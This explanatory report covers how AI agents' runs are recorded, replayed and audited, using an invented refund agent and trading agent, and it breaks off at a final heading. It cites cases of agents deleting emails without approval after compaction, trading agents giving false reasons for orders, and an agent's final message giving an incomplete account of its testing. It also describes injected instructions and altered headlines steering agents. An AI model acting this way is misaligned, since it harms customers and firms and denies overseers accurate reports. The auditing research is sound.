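# Recording and replaying AI decisions: what reconstruction requires and how privacy limits it

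## What it means to record, replay and reconstruct an AI decision

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Most of its actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside programs, such as a database query, a payment or an email. When an action turns out badly, a customer, a manager, a regulator or a court may want to know how it happened. Reconstruction means using records to establish what information a system received, what it did, what it was permitted to do and why it acted. It relies mainly on the trace, the linked and ordered record of one run, which holds the model's inputs and outputs, the tool calls, their results and any human approvals.

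Engineers can also replay a trace by feeding it back through the program, either to watch the run again or to test a change. Replay requires a fairly complete record, and a more complete record contains more information about the people whose affairs the agent handled.

### A refund, step by step

Consider an invented example, an online shop whose agent handles refund requests. A customer writes that she wants to return a kettle that cost €80. Her message gives her name and address and mentions that an illness kept her from sending it back sooner. The run then goes like this:

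1. M1, the first model call. The program sends the model its standing instructions and the customer's message. The model answers with a request to look up the order.
2. Order lookup. The shop's database returns the item, the price, the delivery address and the delivery date, 34 days ago.
3. M2. The model receives everything so far and asks for the returns policy.
4. Policy lookup. The policy promises refunds within 30 days and lets staff make exceptions after that.
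5. M3. The model receives the whole history once more, proposes a full refund as an exception and drafts an email.
6. Human approval. An employee reads the proposal and approves it.
7. Refund payment. The program calls the payment service, which returns a receipt.
8. Email. The program sends the customer the drafted message.

### Four questions about the same run

Suppose an auditor later picks out this refund because it broke the 30-day rule. The auditor may want to know what happened, what input the model received, why it acted, and whether it would act the same way again. The auditor would need different records to answer each question.

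To establish what happened, the auditor needs the eight steps in order, with the time, arguments and result of every call, and the approving employee's name and decision. The receipt matters because a request to pay €80 does not prove that any money moved. Ordinary logging may not record all of this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used open standard for monitoring software, cover the model's name, the name of each tool and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Developers must switch on the recording of tool calls' arguments and results. With the default settings, the auditor would learn that the program ran its refund tool, but not the amount.

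The information given to the model is the exact input to M1, M2 and M3, including the standing instructions and the descriptions of the available tools. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing any of this by default because it is large and often sensitive.

Why the agent acted is the hardest of the four to establish. Many models write out their reasoning as they work towards an answer, and the shop can store that text, but finding out whether it gives the real reason takes separate experiments. The order of events can also mislead. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a refund agent that receives a customer message with a hidden instruction to pay out in full. The agent decided on the refund one step before it called the payment tool, so blaming the tool call would be a mistake. Giving the transcript to another model and asking which step went wrong does not help much either. Shah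 cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for this task.

A record of a single run can't show whether the agent would do the same thing again. To find out, the auditor has to repeat at least part of the run, which is possible only if the shop kept the inputs, the model version and the settings.

### The conversation and the text actually sent

An organization that stores every message and tool result may still not know what text its model received. Models accept a limited amount of text at once, and when a session approaches the limit, software shortens the history before the next call. The usual method is compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the earlier conversation. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents do this, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the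 model less accurate.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would still follow an instruction after its session was compacted. They asked the agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but to delete nothing until they approved. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message urged the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait for approval.

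The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost and in 2 of the 25 where it survived. An investigator who had only the full conversation would see the instruction and conclude that the agent had disobeyed it, although in most of these sessions the agent no longer had it. Losing the instruction does not explain every deletion, since the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when Wang and colleagues restated it right after compaction. The inbox test used one model and one summarising prompt. In their wider tests, which used several summarising methods, an average of only 17% of such instructions survived.

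The refund run is too short to need compaction, but a dispute that lasts for weeks is long enough to need it. If the customer wrote early on that she wanted an exchange and not a refund, a summary could lose that. Comparing the full conversation with the text sent to M3 would show that she made the request and that the summary given to the model left it out.

Keeping the text sent to the model is harder when the provider's servers shorten it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text before the prompt reaches the model. The customer's program keeps the full history, and the response reports how many results the server cleared and how many tokens they took up. If someone saved those counts and the settings, a reviewer could use them and the oldest-first rule to work out which results were removed. This is not possible with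 OpenAI's server-side compaction, which returns an encrypted item that the documentation calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The customer can store the item and send it back to continue the conversation, but cannot read what the model received.

### Record and replay in ordinary software

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. Some faults appear once in a thousand runs and disappear when a programmer tries to investigate them. The free debugging tool rr, which began at Mozilla, lets a developer record such a failure once and replay the identical run as often as needed.

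Record and replay works because a processor, given the same starting state and inputs, nearly always does the same thing. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes drawing a boundary around the program, recording everything that crosses into it and any source of chance within it, and letting the processor recompute the rest on replay. In rr, the boundary lies between the program and the core of the operating system. The inputs that cross it are mainly the results of system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to read a file) and the timing of interruptions.

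During replay, when the program reaches a system call, rr stops it, skips the instruction and writes the recorded result into memory, so the replayed program opens no files and performs no disk operations. Recording can slow Firefox's test suites by as little as a factor of 1.2. The hard part is capturing every input. Robert O'Callahan told Communications of the ACM that record-and-replay "tends to be all or nothing". One missing input can change everything the program does afterwards.

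### Where the method fits an agent and where it strains

The refund program has an edge of the same kind. The ordinary code inside it assembles each prompt, interprets the model's answer and makes the next call. The model, the database, the payment service and the employee are outside. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a recorder that works at this edge. Developers mark each point where the program calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route, and the software saves the input and output every time the program passes that point. Each recording took a median of 23 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes. Temporal, whose software runs long business processes, similarly runs each call to a database, an outside service or a model once and reuses the stored result in any later replay.

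The comparison with rr is loose because a developer uses rr to find a fault inside the boundary, in code that the processor executes again. In an agent, the decision of most interest happens in the model, which is outside the boundary. The shop cannot simply move the boundary to include the model, because another company hosts it and may change or withdraw it, and because a hosted model can return different answers to identical input.

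Outside data change as well. A month later the database lists the kettle as refunded, and the shop may have rewritten its policy. *Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts what a run depends on into things a computer can compute again, things someone can save a copy of, and things nobody captured, which no replay can cover. The policy text is easy to copy, but it is easy to forget to record a reading of the computer's clock. If the program uses the clock to calculate the order's age and no one has marked that step, a replay gets 64 days where the original got 34. Even a faultless replay shows only that the run is consistent with its own record, and outside data may have changed since the run.

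A replay should not repeat some actions, such as refunding a customer. If it called the payment service again, the customer would be refunded twice. Returning the stored receipt avoids this. For developers who do want to run the payment code again, Chawla and Koul advise pointing it at a sandbox, a test environment where no real money moves. Payment services also offer some protection. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that a program can attach a unique key to a request, and that a second request with the same key gets the first result back instead of acting again. This works only if the replay sends the original key, so a program that generates a new key on each run would pay again.

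### Playback, rerun and what-if replay

Writers on agents use the word "replay" for several different operations, so it helps to keep three names apart.

Playback feeds the recorded model and tool responses back to the program without calling the model or tools again. The refund program starts from the customer's message, requests M1 and gets its stored answer, requests the order and gets the stored order, and continues this way to the stored receipt. No money moves and no email is sent. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, adds a strict mode that compares the new run with the old one event by event and stops at the first difference. A run with no differences is good evidence that the log holds everything the program needed, but it doesn't test the model's judgement, because playback always returns M3's stored answer.

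A rerun calls the model again on the recorded input and compares the new answer with the old one. The auditor would send M3 the same instructions, message, order and policy, look at the proposal, and stop before the payment. The comparison needs care because runs that reach the same decision can take different steps. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran whole agents repeatedly on synthetic financial tasks with simulated tools. One configuration, using Claude Sonnet 4, reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a record with a negative trade price, all three trials ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that alerts a human. Similarly, three reruns of the shop's agent could propose the same refund even if the agent never looked up the policy in one of them.

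What-if replay changes one recorded item to see whether the decision changes. Here, the auditor deletes the remark about the illness from M3's input, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the model still proposes an exception. Shah lists five such interventions: generating a decision again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool result, editing the history, and swapping the model. One changed answer proves little, because answers vary even when nothing is changed. Shah therefore runs each version many times and measures how much the share of bad outcomes shifts.

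Drawing M1 again also produces a new M2 and M3, so an early step can seem to have caused the result when it didn't. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new draw still changes the outcome. The method found the right step in artificial cases with a known cause. That is a sensible check, but those cases are very different from a disputed refund.

Developers can also replay a record through a changed program. One incident that Chawla and Koul recorded is a refund whose amount came from the order number. Their test replays the model's first answer from the record and runs a corrected refund tool to see whether its cap on the amount blocks the payment. Across six incidents, such tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code every time. But Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together and simulated the model, so the result confirms that the mechanism works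 but is weak evidence of how many faults it would catch in practice.

### Which parts of the run identify the customer

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. *What is personal data?*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, gives names, addresses and health records as examples, and the refund run contains the first two and a remark about health. A person can also be identified indirectly, through a number that leads to them, so fields that look harmless can be personal data too.

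| Record | Contents | Link to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Name, address, request, remark about illness | Direct |
| Inputs to M1, M2 and M3 | The whole message each time, plus results so far | Direct, in three further copies |
| Order lookup | Order number, item, delivery date, address | Direct through the address, indirect through the order number |
| Policy lookup | Search terms, policy text | None, unless the model put her details in the search terms |
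| Output of M3 | Proposed refund, reasons, draft email | Direct; the reasons may repeat the remark |
| Human approval | Decision, time, employee's name | Indirect; also personal data about the employee |
| Refund payment | Amount, payment reference, receipt | Indirect |
| Email | Name, email address, text | Direct |

The remark about the illness is stored in at least four places, because every model call included the full history. Anyone who has to remove it must find every copy.

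Data minimisation is the legal principle that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. To check that refunds match the price paid, the shop needs the order and the receipt but not the message. The message becomes relevant if the shop wants to find out why the agent broke the 30-day rule, because the illness it mentions may be the reason. One compromise, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems with sensitive content, is to store the texts separately and keep only references to them in the trace, so that fewer people can open them.

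Pseudonymisation replaces identifying details with codes that someone can reverse only with additional information. The legal definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Pseudonymisation*, requires the organisation to keep that information separately and under safeguards. The shop might turn the customer's name into "C-17" and lock the list of codes away. It would also have to replace the address, order number and payment reference, and the remark about the illness would remain, attached to C-17.

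Such changes also affect replay. Nakajima's software files each model response under a hash, a short code computed from the entire request. Replacing a name with "C-17" changes the hash, so the program can't find the stored response unless someone recomputes the hashes too. Rerunning the model on the altered text would give it a slightly different input. With pseudonymisation, an authorised person can restore the original wording first. Chawla and Koul instead strip sensitive values before saving anything, which protects the customer better but leaves no original to restore.

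## One trading order: the records needed to explain a single decision

The refund agent finished in a single run, so one trace could hold nearly everything an auditor needed. But trading agents often keep memory between sessions, so a note from Monday can lead to an order on Friday. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on such agents and follows one invented trade in shares of the chip maker Nvidia.

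One proposed test is whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. The records would have to cover the agent's inputs, the context it retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. Retrieved context is stored material, such as a note from an earlier session, that the program adds to the model's input.

### From an altered headline to a loss

On Day 1, an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches the agent's news feed. NVDA is Nvidia's stock symbol, and an upgrade means an analyst has raised their rating of the share. The agent saves the belief "NVDA outlook positive" in its memory. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders 1,000 more on Day 5, with an unrelated bond trade in between. On Day 9, a loss prompts the firm to review what happened.

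The trade is fictional, but researchers have tested this kind of attack. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov altered headlines on a single day, using look-alike letters and hidden text. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 points in the worst case. In another experiment, AutoRedTrader, 69% of the fake news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

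### The record of the Day 5 order

Ren and colleagues write out what a complete record of the Day 5 order would hold.

| Field | Entry | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | Headline "NVDA upgraded", from news feed N on Day 1; Nvidia prices up to Day 5 | Internal record, open to checking against outside sources |
| Retrieved context | Belief "NVDA outlook positive", dated Day 1, with a link to the headline | Internal record |
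| Model and settings | Which model and version ran on Day 5, and with what prompt template and sampling settings | Internal record |
| Rationale and confidence | "Upgrade signals upside"; 90% | Agent's own account |
| Intent and authorisation | Intent to buy 1,000 shares; successful check against a limit of 3,000 shares; desk head's approval | Internal record |
| Fill (the part of the order that the broker carried out) | 800 of 1,000 shares, according to the broker's confirmation | Outside record |
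| Replay | Same action in most reruns on identical inputs | Repeat performance |

A reviewer has to rely on the agent's account only for the rationale. The reviewer can check the headline against the news source's archive and find that the source never carried it. There is a separate error in the fill, because the agent's books show 3,000 Nvidia shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800. If the agent later tried to sell all the shares in its books, it would offer 200 that the firm did not have.

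The fields also need links between them. The proposed format links the belief to the headline it came from, the order to the belief it used, the fill to the broker's confirmation, and the order to its replay. A label on each link shows whether software observed it, the agent declared it, or someone inferred it afterwards.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to connect agents' records to their sources, explains why those marks matter. Software can log that the belief was part of the model's input on Day 5, but the log can't show that the order depended on it. Testing that requires replaying the decision without the belief.

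The record has two gaps. It has no separate field for tool calls, although the test includes them. If the agent searched for more news before ordering, the reviewer would want the search and its results. The record also includes the desk head's approval but not what the desk head saw. If the desk head read only "upgrade signals upside" before approving the order, they did not check the headline independently.

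### Ten signals and what each would reveal

A single record may not be enough to judge the agent, so Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of evidence, which they call signals. The table orders them by how often published studies record them, from most to least.

| Signal | What it would reveal about the Nvidia trade |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent's stated reason for buying, "upgrade signals upside", and its 90% confidence |
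| Time-stamped inputs | When the headline arrived and from which feed, so that a reviewer can find it missing from the source |
| Model version and configuration | Whether the same model and prompt produced both orders |
| Messages between agents | How the belief travelled, if one agent reads the news and another trades |
| Evaluation over time | That the agent's past calls at 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time |
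| State and memory | That the agent wrote the belief on Day 1 and read it on Days 3 and 5 |
| Order linked to intent | Which belief and which check against the trading limit stood behind the Day 5 order |
| Human intervention | Who released the Day 5 order |
| External records | The broker's 2,800 shares against the agent's 3,000 |
| Identical-input replay | Whether the agent makes the same Day 5 decision again, with and without the headline |

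Some of these signals need more than the Day 5 record. Nobody can tell from one order that a stated confidence of "90%" really means about 60%, because that takes a history of past calls and their outcomes. Messages between agents matter only if the firm divides the work among several agents, as many experimental systems do with separate analysts, traders and risk managers.

A what-if replay of the Day 5 decision could be misleading if it removed only the headline. The agent might buy again because its memory still contained the belief, derived from that headline, that the outlook was positive. A fair test would remove both the headline and the belief.

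### When the cause lies in an earlier run

Suppose the reviewer had only the trace of the Day 5 run, and the stored belief had no link to its source. The trace would show a positive belief, recent prices, a rationale that fits them and an approved order. Nothing in it would look wrong, because the false headline arrived in a different run four days earlier.

To trace the belief back, the reviewer needs a record made when the agent saved it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends storing each memory with its source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence and any later changes. It also recommends recording each time an agent retrieves the memory and what the agent then does with it. With both kinds of record, the reviewer can trace the belief back to the headline and forward to the orders on Days 3 and 5, and can exclude the Day 4 bond trade.

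Nobody can reliably add this history later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that without it auditors can inspect only the memory's current contents. If the agent had replaced its belief with "NVDA outlook negative" on Day 8, a reviewer on Day 9 might find only the new version.

A memory may cite a source that doesn't support it. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that agents had written from earlier interactions. They compared each memory with the passages it cited, then added other passages from before the memory was written. The wider history supported nearly 60% of the memories that had looked unsupported from their citations. Between 17% and 21% of the memories remained unsupported. These figures are approximate, because models made the initial judgements and the search covered only part of the history.

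An agent can introduce errors by combining true facts into a stronger claim, such as by adding a cause or reporting a plan as something that happened. "NVDA outlook positive" is a stronger claim of this kind, since even a genuine upgrade would be one analyst's opinion. The reviewer therefore needs the wording of the headline as well as the agent's summary of it. Liu and Zhao used models to check memories before saving them, but the models let through between 59% and 89% of the unsupported ones.

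The harm from a false memory can appear long after the event, or not at all. Ren and colleagues describe TradeTrap, an experiment in which researchers tampered with a trading agent's stored state. The agent lost 61% in one test while its risk controls failed, and the false memories persisted across sessions. Na and colleagues attacked teams of trading agents and found that the median loss from a successful attack was zero. A firm that investigates only losses would miss many such cases. If Nvidia's price had risen by Day 9, for example, the firm might never have looked for the false headline.

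### How much weight each record can bear

Ren and colleagues rank evidence much as an auditor would, mainly by how independent it is of the agent. The agent's own account, which includes its written reasoning and stated confidence, ranks lowest. In experiments, trading agents have given false reasons for their orders. Internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and memory, rank above the agent's account.

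Repeat performance ranks next, in which a reviewer runs the decision again or tests the agent under changed conditions. Inspection of the model ranks higher. Researchers examine the model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigns to words, which usually requires more access than users of a hosted model have. Outside confirmation from a broker, an exchange or a public blockchain ranks highest.

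Inspection can help identify what the model had already learned, which no log of inputs contains. Glasserman and Lin used a model to judge news headlines with and without the company's name. Within the period covered by the model's training data, the headlines without names led to better returns, because the general information the model had learned about the companies interfered with its judgments. An agent trading Nvidia could likewise be responding partly to what it learned about the company in training.

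A highly ranked piece of evidence is more trustworthy, but it may not answer the question at hand. The broker's confirmation is excellent evidence that 800 shares changed hands, but it doesn't explain why the agent bought them. Rerunning the decision also relies on lower-ranked internal records, so if the inputs were saved wrongly, the rerun repeats the mistake. Even with correct inputs, a model's answers can vary between runs.

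An internal record is worth including only if the agent can't change it. Ren and colleagues treat any log that the agent can rewrite, however detailed, as the agent's own account. *From Agent Traces to Trust* compared recording systems and found that none of their descriptions mentioned protection against later changes, so a reviewer would have to trust whoever held the records.

Ren and colleagues conclude from the ranking that, at every stage an agent touches, the firm should have at least one source of evidence that the agent doesn't control. For the Nvidia trade, the news source's archive could provide this evidence for the headline, and the broker's statement could provide it for the shares.

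### What published studies record

To find out how many existing systems could produce such a record, Ren and colleagues checked which of the ten signals each study in their review records as evidence about an agent's behaviour. For example, comparing a model's behaviour before and after the end of its training data counted as recording its version, but only naming the model did not.

Studies most often recorded reasoning and time-stamped inputs. Only a few linked orders to intentions, recorded human decisions, used outside records or repeated decisions on identical inputs. Many recorded none of the ten signals, mostly because they scored answers or ran simulations without keeping records of individual decisions.

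Ren and colleagues consider five elements necessary: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. This list differs from the test at the start of the survey, which includes retrieved context and tool calls but not reasoning or the model version. The difference matters for the Nvidia trade, because a study could record time-stamped inputs, reasoning and the model version and still omit the stored belief.

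The closest studies are missing different records. *NextFund* (2026) describes a platform for comparing AI portfolio managers. The platform saves the managers' observations, decisions and trade results, along with analysts' signals. Ren and colleagues credit it with recording inputs, reasoning and order links. Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, records the same three. FinAbstain, a forecasting system, records inputs, reasoning and referrals to a person.

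In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) describe a design in which an agent can only propose a trade. Separate software checks the proposal against the agent's mandate, the current policy and the required approvals, then issues a single-use permission for that exact trade. Gong and colleagues argue that a firm must keep evidence from before and after the action, because it cannot prove that a trade was authorised from the receipt alone, or that it went through from the decision alone. The Nvidia order illustrates both problems, since the broker's confirmation omits the 3,000-share limit and the approval does not show that 200 shares went unfilled.

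Gong and colleagues' design also saves a code for the reason the software allowed or refused each trade, separately from the model's rationale. A reviewer could learn from the code why the agent was allowed to buy Nvidia, but not why it chose to. Gong and colleagues tested the design on 48 prepared cases without a live model, which showed that the records can fit together but not that a trading firm would keep them reliably.

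The finding that no study records everything is provisional, and a single overlooked study could overturn it. One person did all the coding, working from summaries instead of full papers for many studies, so a signal described only in the full text would have counted as missing. The broader pattern, that studies often record reasoning but seldom record approvals or include outside records, is less sensitive to such errors. But it describes published research, most of which aimed to build or score agents rather than prepare for an audit. Trading firms may privately store quite different records.

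### Linking a readable account to its records

A manager or regulator is unlikely to read thousands of log entries. Ren and colleagues would accept a readable account instead, provided every statement cites the records behind it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that links statements to records in this way.

LEDGER runs beside a working agent and copies the transcript of its session unchanged. It then arranges the session in three layers:

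1. Trace records hold individual messages, tool calls, results and other events, each with a pointer to its place in the transcript. Ordinary code extracts them and flags any lines it doesn't recognise.
2. Evidence nodes group records that belong together, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots get nodes of their own.
3. Workflow nodes group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting data, doing the work, checking it and stating a conclusion.

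A model builds the upper two layers and draws labelled links between the nodes. A label can mark a file that a step used, a check on an earlier result, or the evidence for a claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the final answer, follow its links to the evidence and open the original records. For the Nvidia trade, the sentence "the Day 5 order relied on a headline the source never carried" would need links to the order, the belief, the headline and a search of the source's archive.

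Kim and colleagues demonstrate the software on two sessions with Codex. In one, the agent analysed hourly air-quality readings. Links led from the daily pattern it reported to the tables and plot, then to the script that made them, including a failed first attempt and the repair. In the other, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. It wrote a version that passed its tests, then noticed a problem with missing nodes, fixed it and tested again. The agent's final message mentioned one passing run, but the trace distinguished the two and showed what each had tested.

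These examples show that a reviewer can get from a conclusion to its evidence without reading the whole transcript. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the links are correct or test whether reviewers find more errors with the software. They acknowledge that the model's groupings and links may be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. LEDGER stores each session separately, so someone would have to add links between sessions to connect a Day 5 order to a Day 1 headline.

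Ren and colleagues propose, but have not built, a system for trading firms with a similar division of labour. Ordinary software would keep the records, replay decisions and compare the trading agent's books with the broker's. An AI auditor, built on a different model from the agent and unable to change any record, would draft findings that cite the records, and a person would sign off the findings.

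### What brokers must already record

The federal rule *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, published in eCFR, predates AI agents. It requires US brokerage firms to write a memorandum, commonly called an order ticket, for each brokerage order, whether or not the order goes through. The ticket shows the order's terms, the account, the price, and the times the firm received the order and sent it on. It also identifies the employee responsible for the account and, with some exceptions, anyone else who entered or accepted the order. According to *SEA Rule 17a-3 and Related Interpretations*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, firms should prepare the ticket at the time of the transaction.

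If the Nvidia purchase were a brokerage order, its ticket would show an order for 1,000 shares, the times, the price and a responsible employee. It would have no field for the headline, the belief or the model version. When a broker uses its own discretion to place an order, the ticket must record that, but it need not include the reason. When a firm trades for its own account and no customer is on the other side, the memorandum needs only the price and, where feasible, the time of the trade.

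This gap mattered less with conventional trading software. As Ren and colleagues point out, a firm could read the program's rules to see why it had placed an order, and could expect the same version to respond the same way to the same inputs. A language model has no such rules to read, and its memory can change between orders.

The record-keeping rules are stricter about tampering. Under eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, firms must keep order tickets for at least three years. An electronic system must either log every change and deletion, so that the original can be recreated, or store records so that nobody can rewrite or erase them. If applied to an agent's memory, either method would preserve the Day 1 belief even if the agent later replaced it. But the rule covers a firm's required books and records, which do not include agent memory.

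Firms must also keep their business communications, including internal memos, for three years. A message from an analyst agent to a trading agent looks like an internal memo, but Ren and colleagues conclude that the rules do not settle whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved context, memory changes or reasoning. They found no supervisory text that prescribes a record format for agents. The US banking guidance on models, revised in April 2026, does not cover agentic AI.

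FINRA wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI, according to Almazora (2026), *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which writes the record-keeping rules, to explain its view of AI agents on retail brokerage platforms. The SEC is also considering changes to brokers' record-keeping duties, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*.

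## The Auditable Agents proposal: measuring what a trace leaves out

Ren and colleagues' list of signals helps a firm decide which kinds of record to keep, but does not measure how much of a particular run those records captured. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for this. It defines an agent as auditable if someone can use its records to reconstruct what it did, check whether it followed the rules and work out who was responsible.

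### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor wants to reach. For the refund, it might be: "The agent paid €80 on day 34, an employee had approved the exception as the rules require, and nobody has altered the log that shows this." Each of the verdict's five parts depends on a different condition.

| Condition | What the auditor must establish | In the refund run |
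|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | It looked up the order and policy, paid €80 and sent an email |
| Lifecycle coverage | The circumstances, including retries, refusals and approvals | Whether the employee approved the first proposal or had already refused one |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action followed a stated rule | Whether the approval came before the payment |
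| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was behind the action | The payment tool, the agent, the employee and the customer |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have changed the record unnoticed | Whether staff could have added the approval afterwards |

Each condition can fail while the other four hold. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but omits that a policy check blocked a first version of the email and that a person approved the second. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or kept trying different versions until one was allowed.

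### Trace coverage and record fidelity

To measure the refund log, the auditor first lists the actions that matter to the shop's rules. There are five: the order lookup, the policy lookup, the approval, the payment and the email. Trace coverage is the share of what happened that appears in the record at all. Nian and colleagues count only the relevant actions and call the result the action coverage rate:

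trace coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ relevant actions that took place

Suppose the log records the four tool calls but not the approval, which the employee gave on a separate screen. Trace coverage is then 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8.

An entry may still be too thin to use. Record fidelity is the share of the needed fields that survive for each recorded action:

record fidelity = the average, over all recorded relevant actions, of (needed fields kept ÷ needed fields)

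If each action needs four fields (name, time, arguments and result) and the log keeps only the names and times, the log's fidelity is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

Fidelity excludes actions that are missing from the log altogether, so the two numbers have to be read together. The five actions need 20 fields in total, and the log holds eight of them, or 40%. Improving the log can also lower one of the scores. If the shop started recording the time of each approval but nothing else about it, trace coverage would rise to 1 but fidelity would fall to 0.45.

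Both measures also treat all relevant actions alike. Losing the policy lookup costs as much trace coverage as losing the payment.

### Phases of the run

Lifecycle coverage applies the same idea to phases. A phase is an unbroken series of steps of one kind, so a second proposal after a refusal counts as a new phase.

lifecycle coverage = phases that an auditor can identify from the record ÷ phases that took place

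The refund run could have four phases: gathering information (M1, the order lookup, M2 and the policy lookup), making a proposal (M3), approval, and carrying out the decision (the payment and the email). The log records all of them except approval, so lifecycle coverage is 0.75.

Missing phases can be short or long, so Nian and colleagues add a measure called gap burden, the total size of the missing phases in steps or time. The missing approval is only one step out of eight, but if the employee took two hours to give it, the log omits nearly all of the run's duration.

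### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

Policy checkability concerns rules that a computer can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Nian and colleagues allow three results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is inconclusive.

share of decidable rules = rules that the record settles either way ÷ all the rules

Suppose the refund agent has two rules, "refunds need approval" and "no email before payment". The log's names and times are enough to decide the email rule, because they show the payment at 14:05 and the email at 14:06. The log has no information about approval, so that rule is undecidable and the share of decidable rules is one half. This share does not measure good behaviour, because a rule the log showed to be broken would also count as decidable.

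Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents* generalises from such cases. If a rule needs a field that appears in none of the records that could help to decide it, the rule is undecidable. This follows because a rule is decidable only if the records together supply every field it needs. Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", but it means that logging more events in the same format does not help. The shop could log a million refunds this way and be unable to check the approval of any of them. It would also be unable to check any other rule about approvals, such as a rule that large refunds need two of them.

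The proposition does not work in reverse, because a log may have a field for approvals and still lack the entry for a particular refund. Whether a rule is decidable also depends on its exact wording. Names and times show that the payment tool ran before the email tool, but if the rule were "no email until the payment succeeds", the auditor would need the payment's result, and neither rule would be decidable.

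The share also depends on which rules the shop counts. If it added "look up the order before paying" and "look up the policy before paying", names and times would be enough to check both, and the share would rise from one half to three quarters with no change to the log. Comparing two systems by this share makes sense only if both are checked against the same rules.

### Responsibility, integrity and the pass mark

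To assess responsibility, Nian and colleagues trace each action from whatever carried it out back to whoever started it. The chain for the payment runs from the payment tool to the agent, then to the employee who approved it and the customer who asked for it. They measure the share of relevant actions with a complete chain and how far back an auditor can follow each chain before reaching a gap. In the refund log, the payment's chain stops at the agent because the employee is missing, even if another entry names the customer.

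Integrity has four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change the log unnoticed. At the second, the software can only add entries. At the third, the records form a hash chain, in which each one contains a fingerprint of the one before. At the highest, the log has digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Signing an old log raises its level only from that moment on, since someone may have changed it earlier.

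A run counts as auditable if it meets thresholds for trace coverage, fidelity, lifecycle coverage, gap burden, decidable rules, complete responsibility chains and integrity. Nian and colleagues leave the seven values to each organisation and offer no method for setting them. Whether a trace coverage of 0.8 is adequate therefore depends on what the organisation needs to check. For a shop mainly concerned about unapproved refunds, it is close to useless when the missing fifth is the approval.

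### What a standard trace records by default

The invented log is close to what a developer would get by default from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. For a model call, the conventions specify the type of operation and the provider. Where available, they also specify the model requested, the model that answered, the sampling settings, the token counts and the reason the model stopped writing. For a tool call, they recommend recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call. Each entry also has a start and an end time.

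The arguments and results of tool calls are optional, which explains the fidelity of 0.5. The missing approval corresponds to a gap in the predefined operations, which include calling a model, running a tool and retrieving documents, but not asking a person for approval. A developer can define a custom operation for approvals, but has to think of it. Developers may also have to add recording by hand for tools that their own code runs directly, so a default installation could score below 0.8.

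OpenTelemetry also leaves the recording of messages and other content off by default. It cites the content's size and sensitivity, regulations, and organisations that restrict access to user data more tightly than access to operational data. Content recording is easy to switch on. In VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, one setting adds the full prompts, tool arguments and tool results to the trace, as OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows.

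These defaults may change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for the generative AI conventions, and TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, describes the version there as still in development.

### What sampling discards

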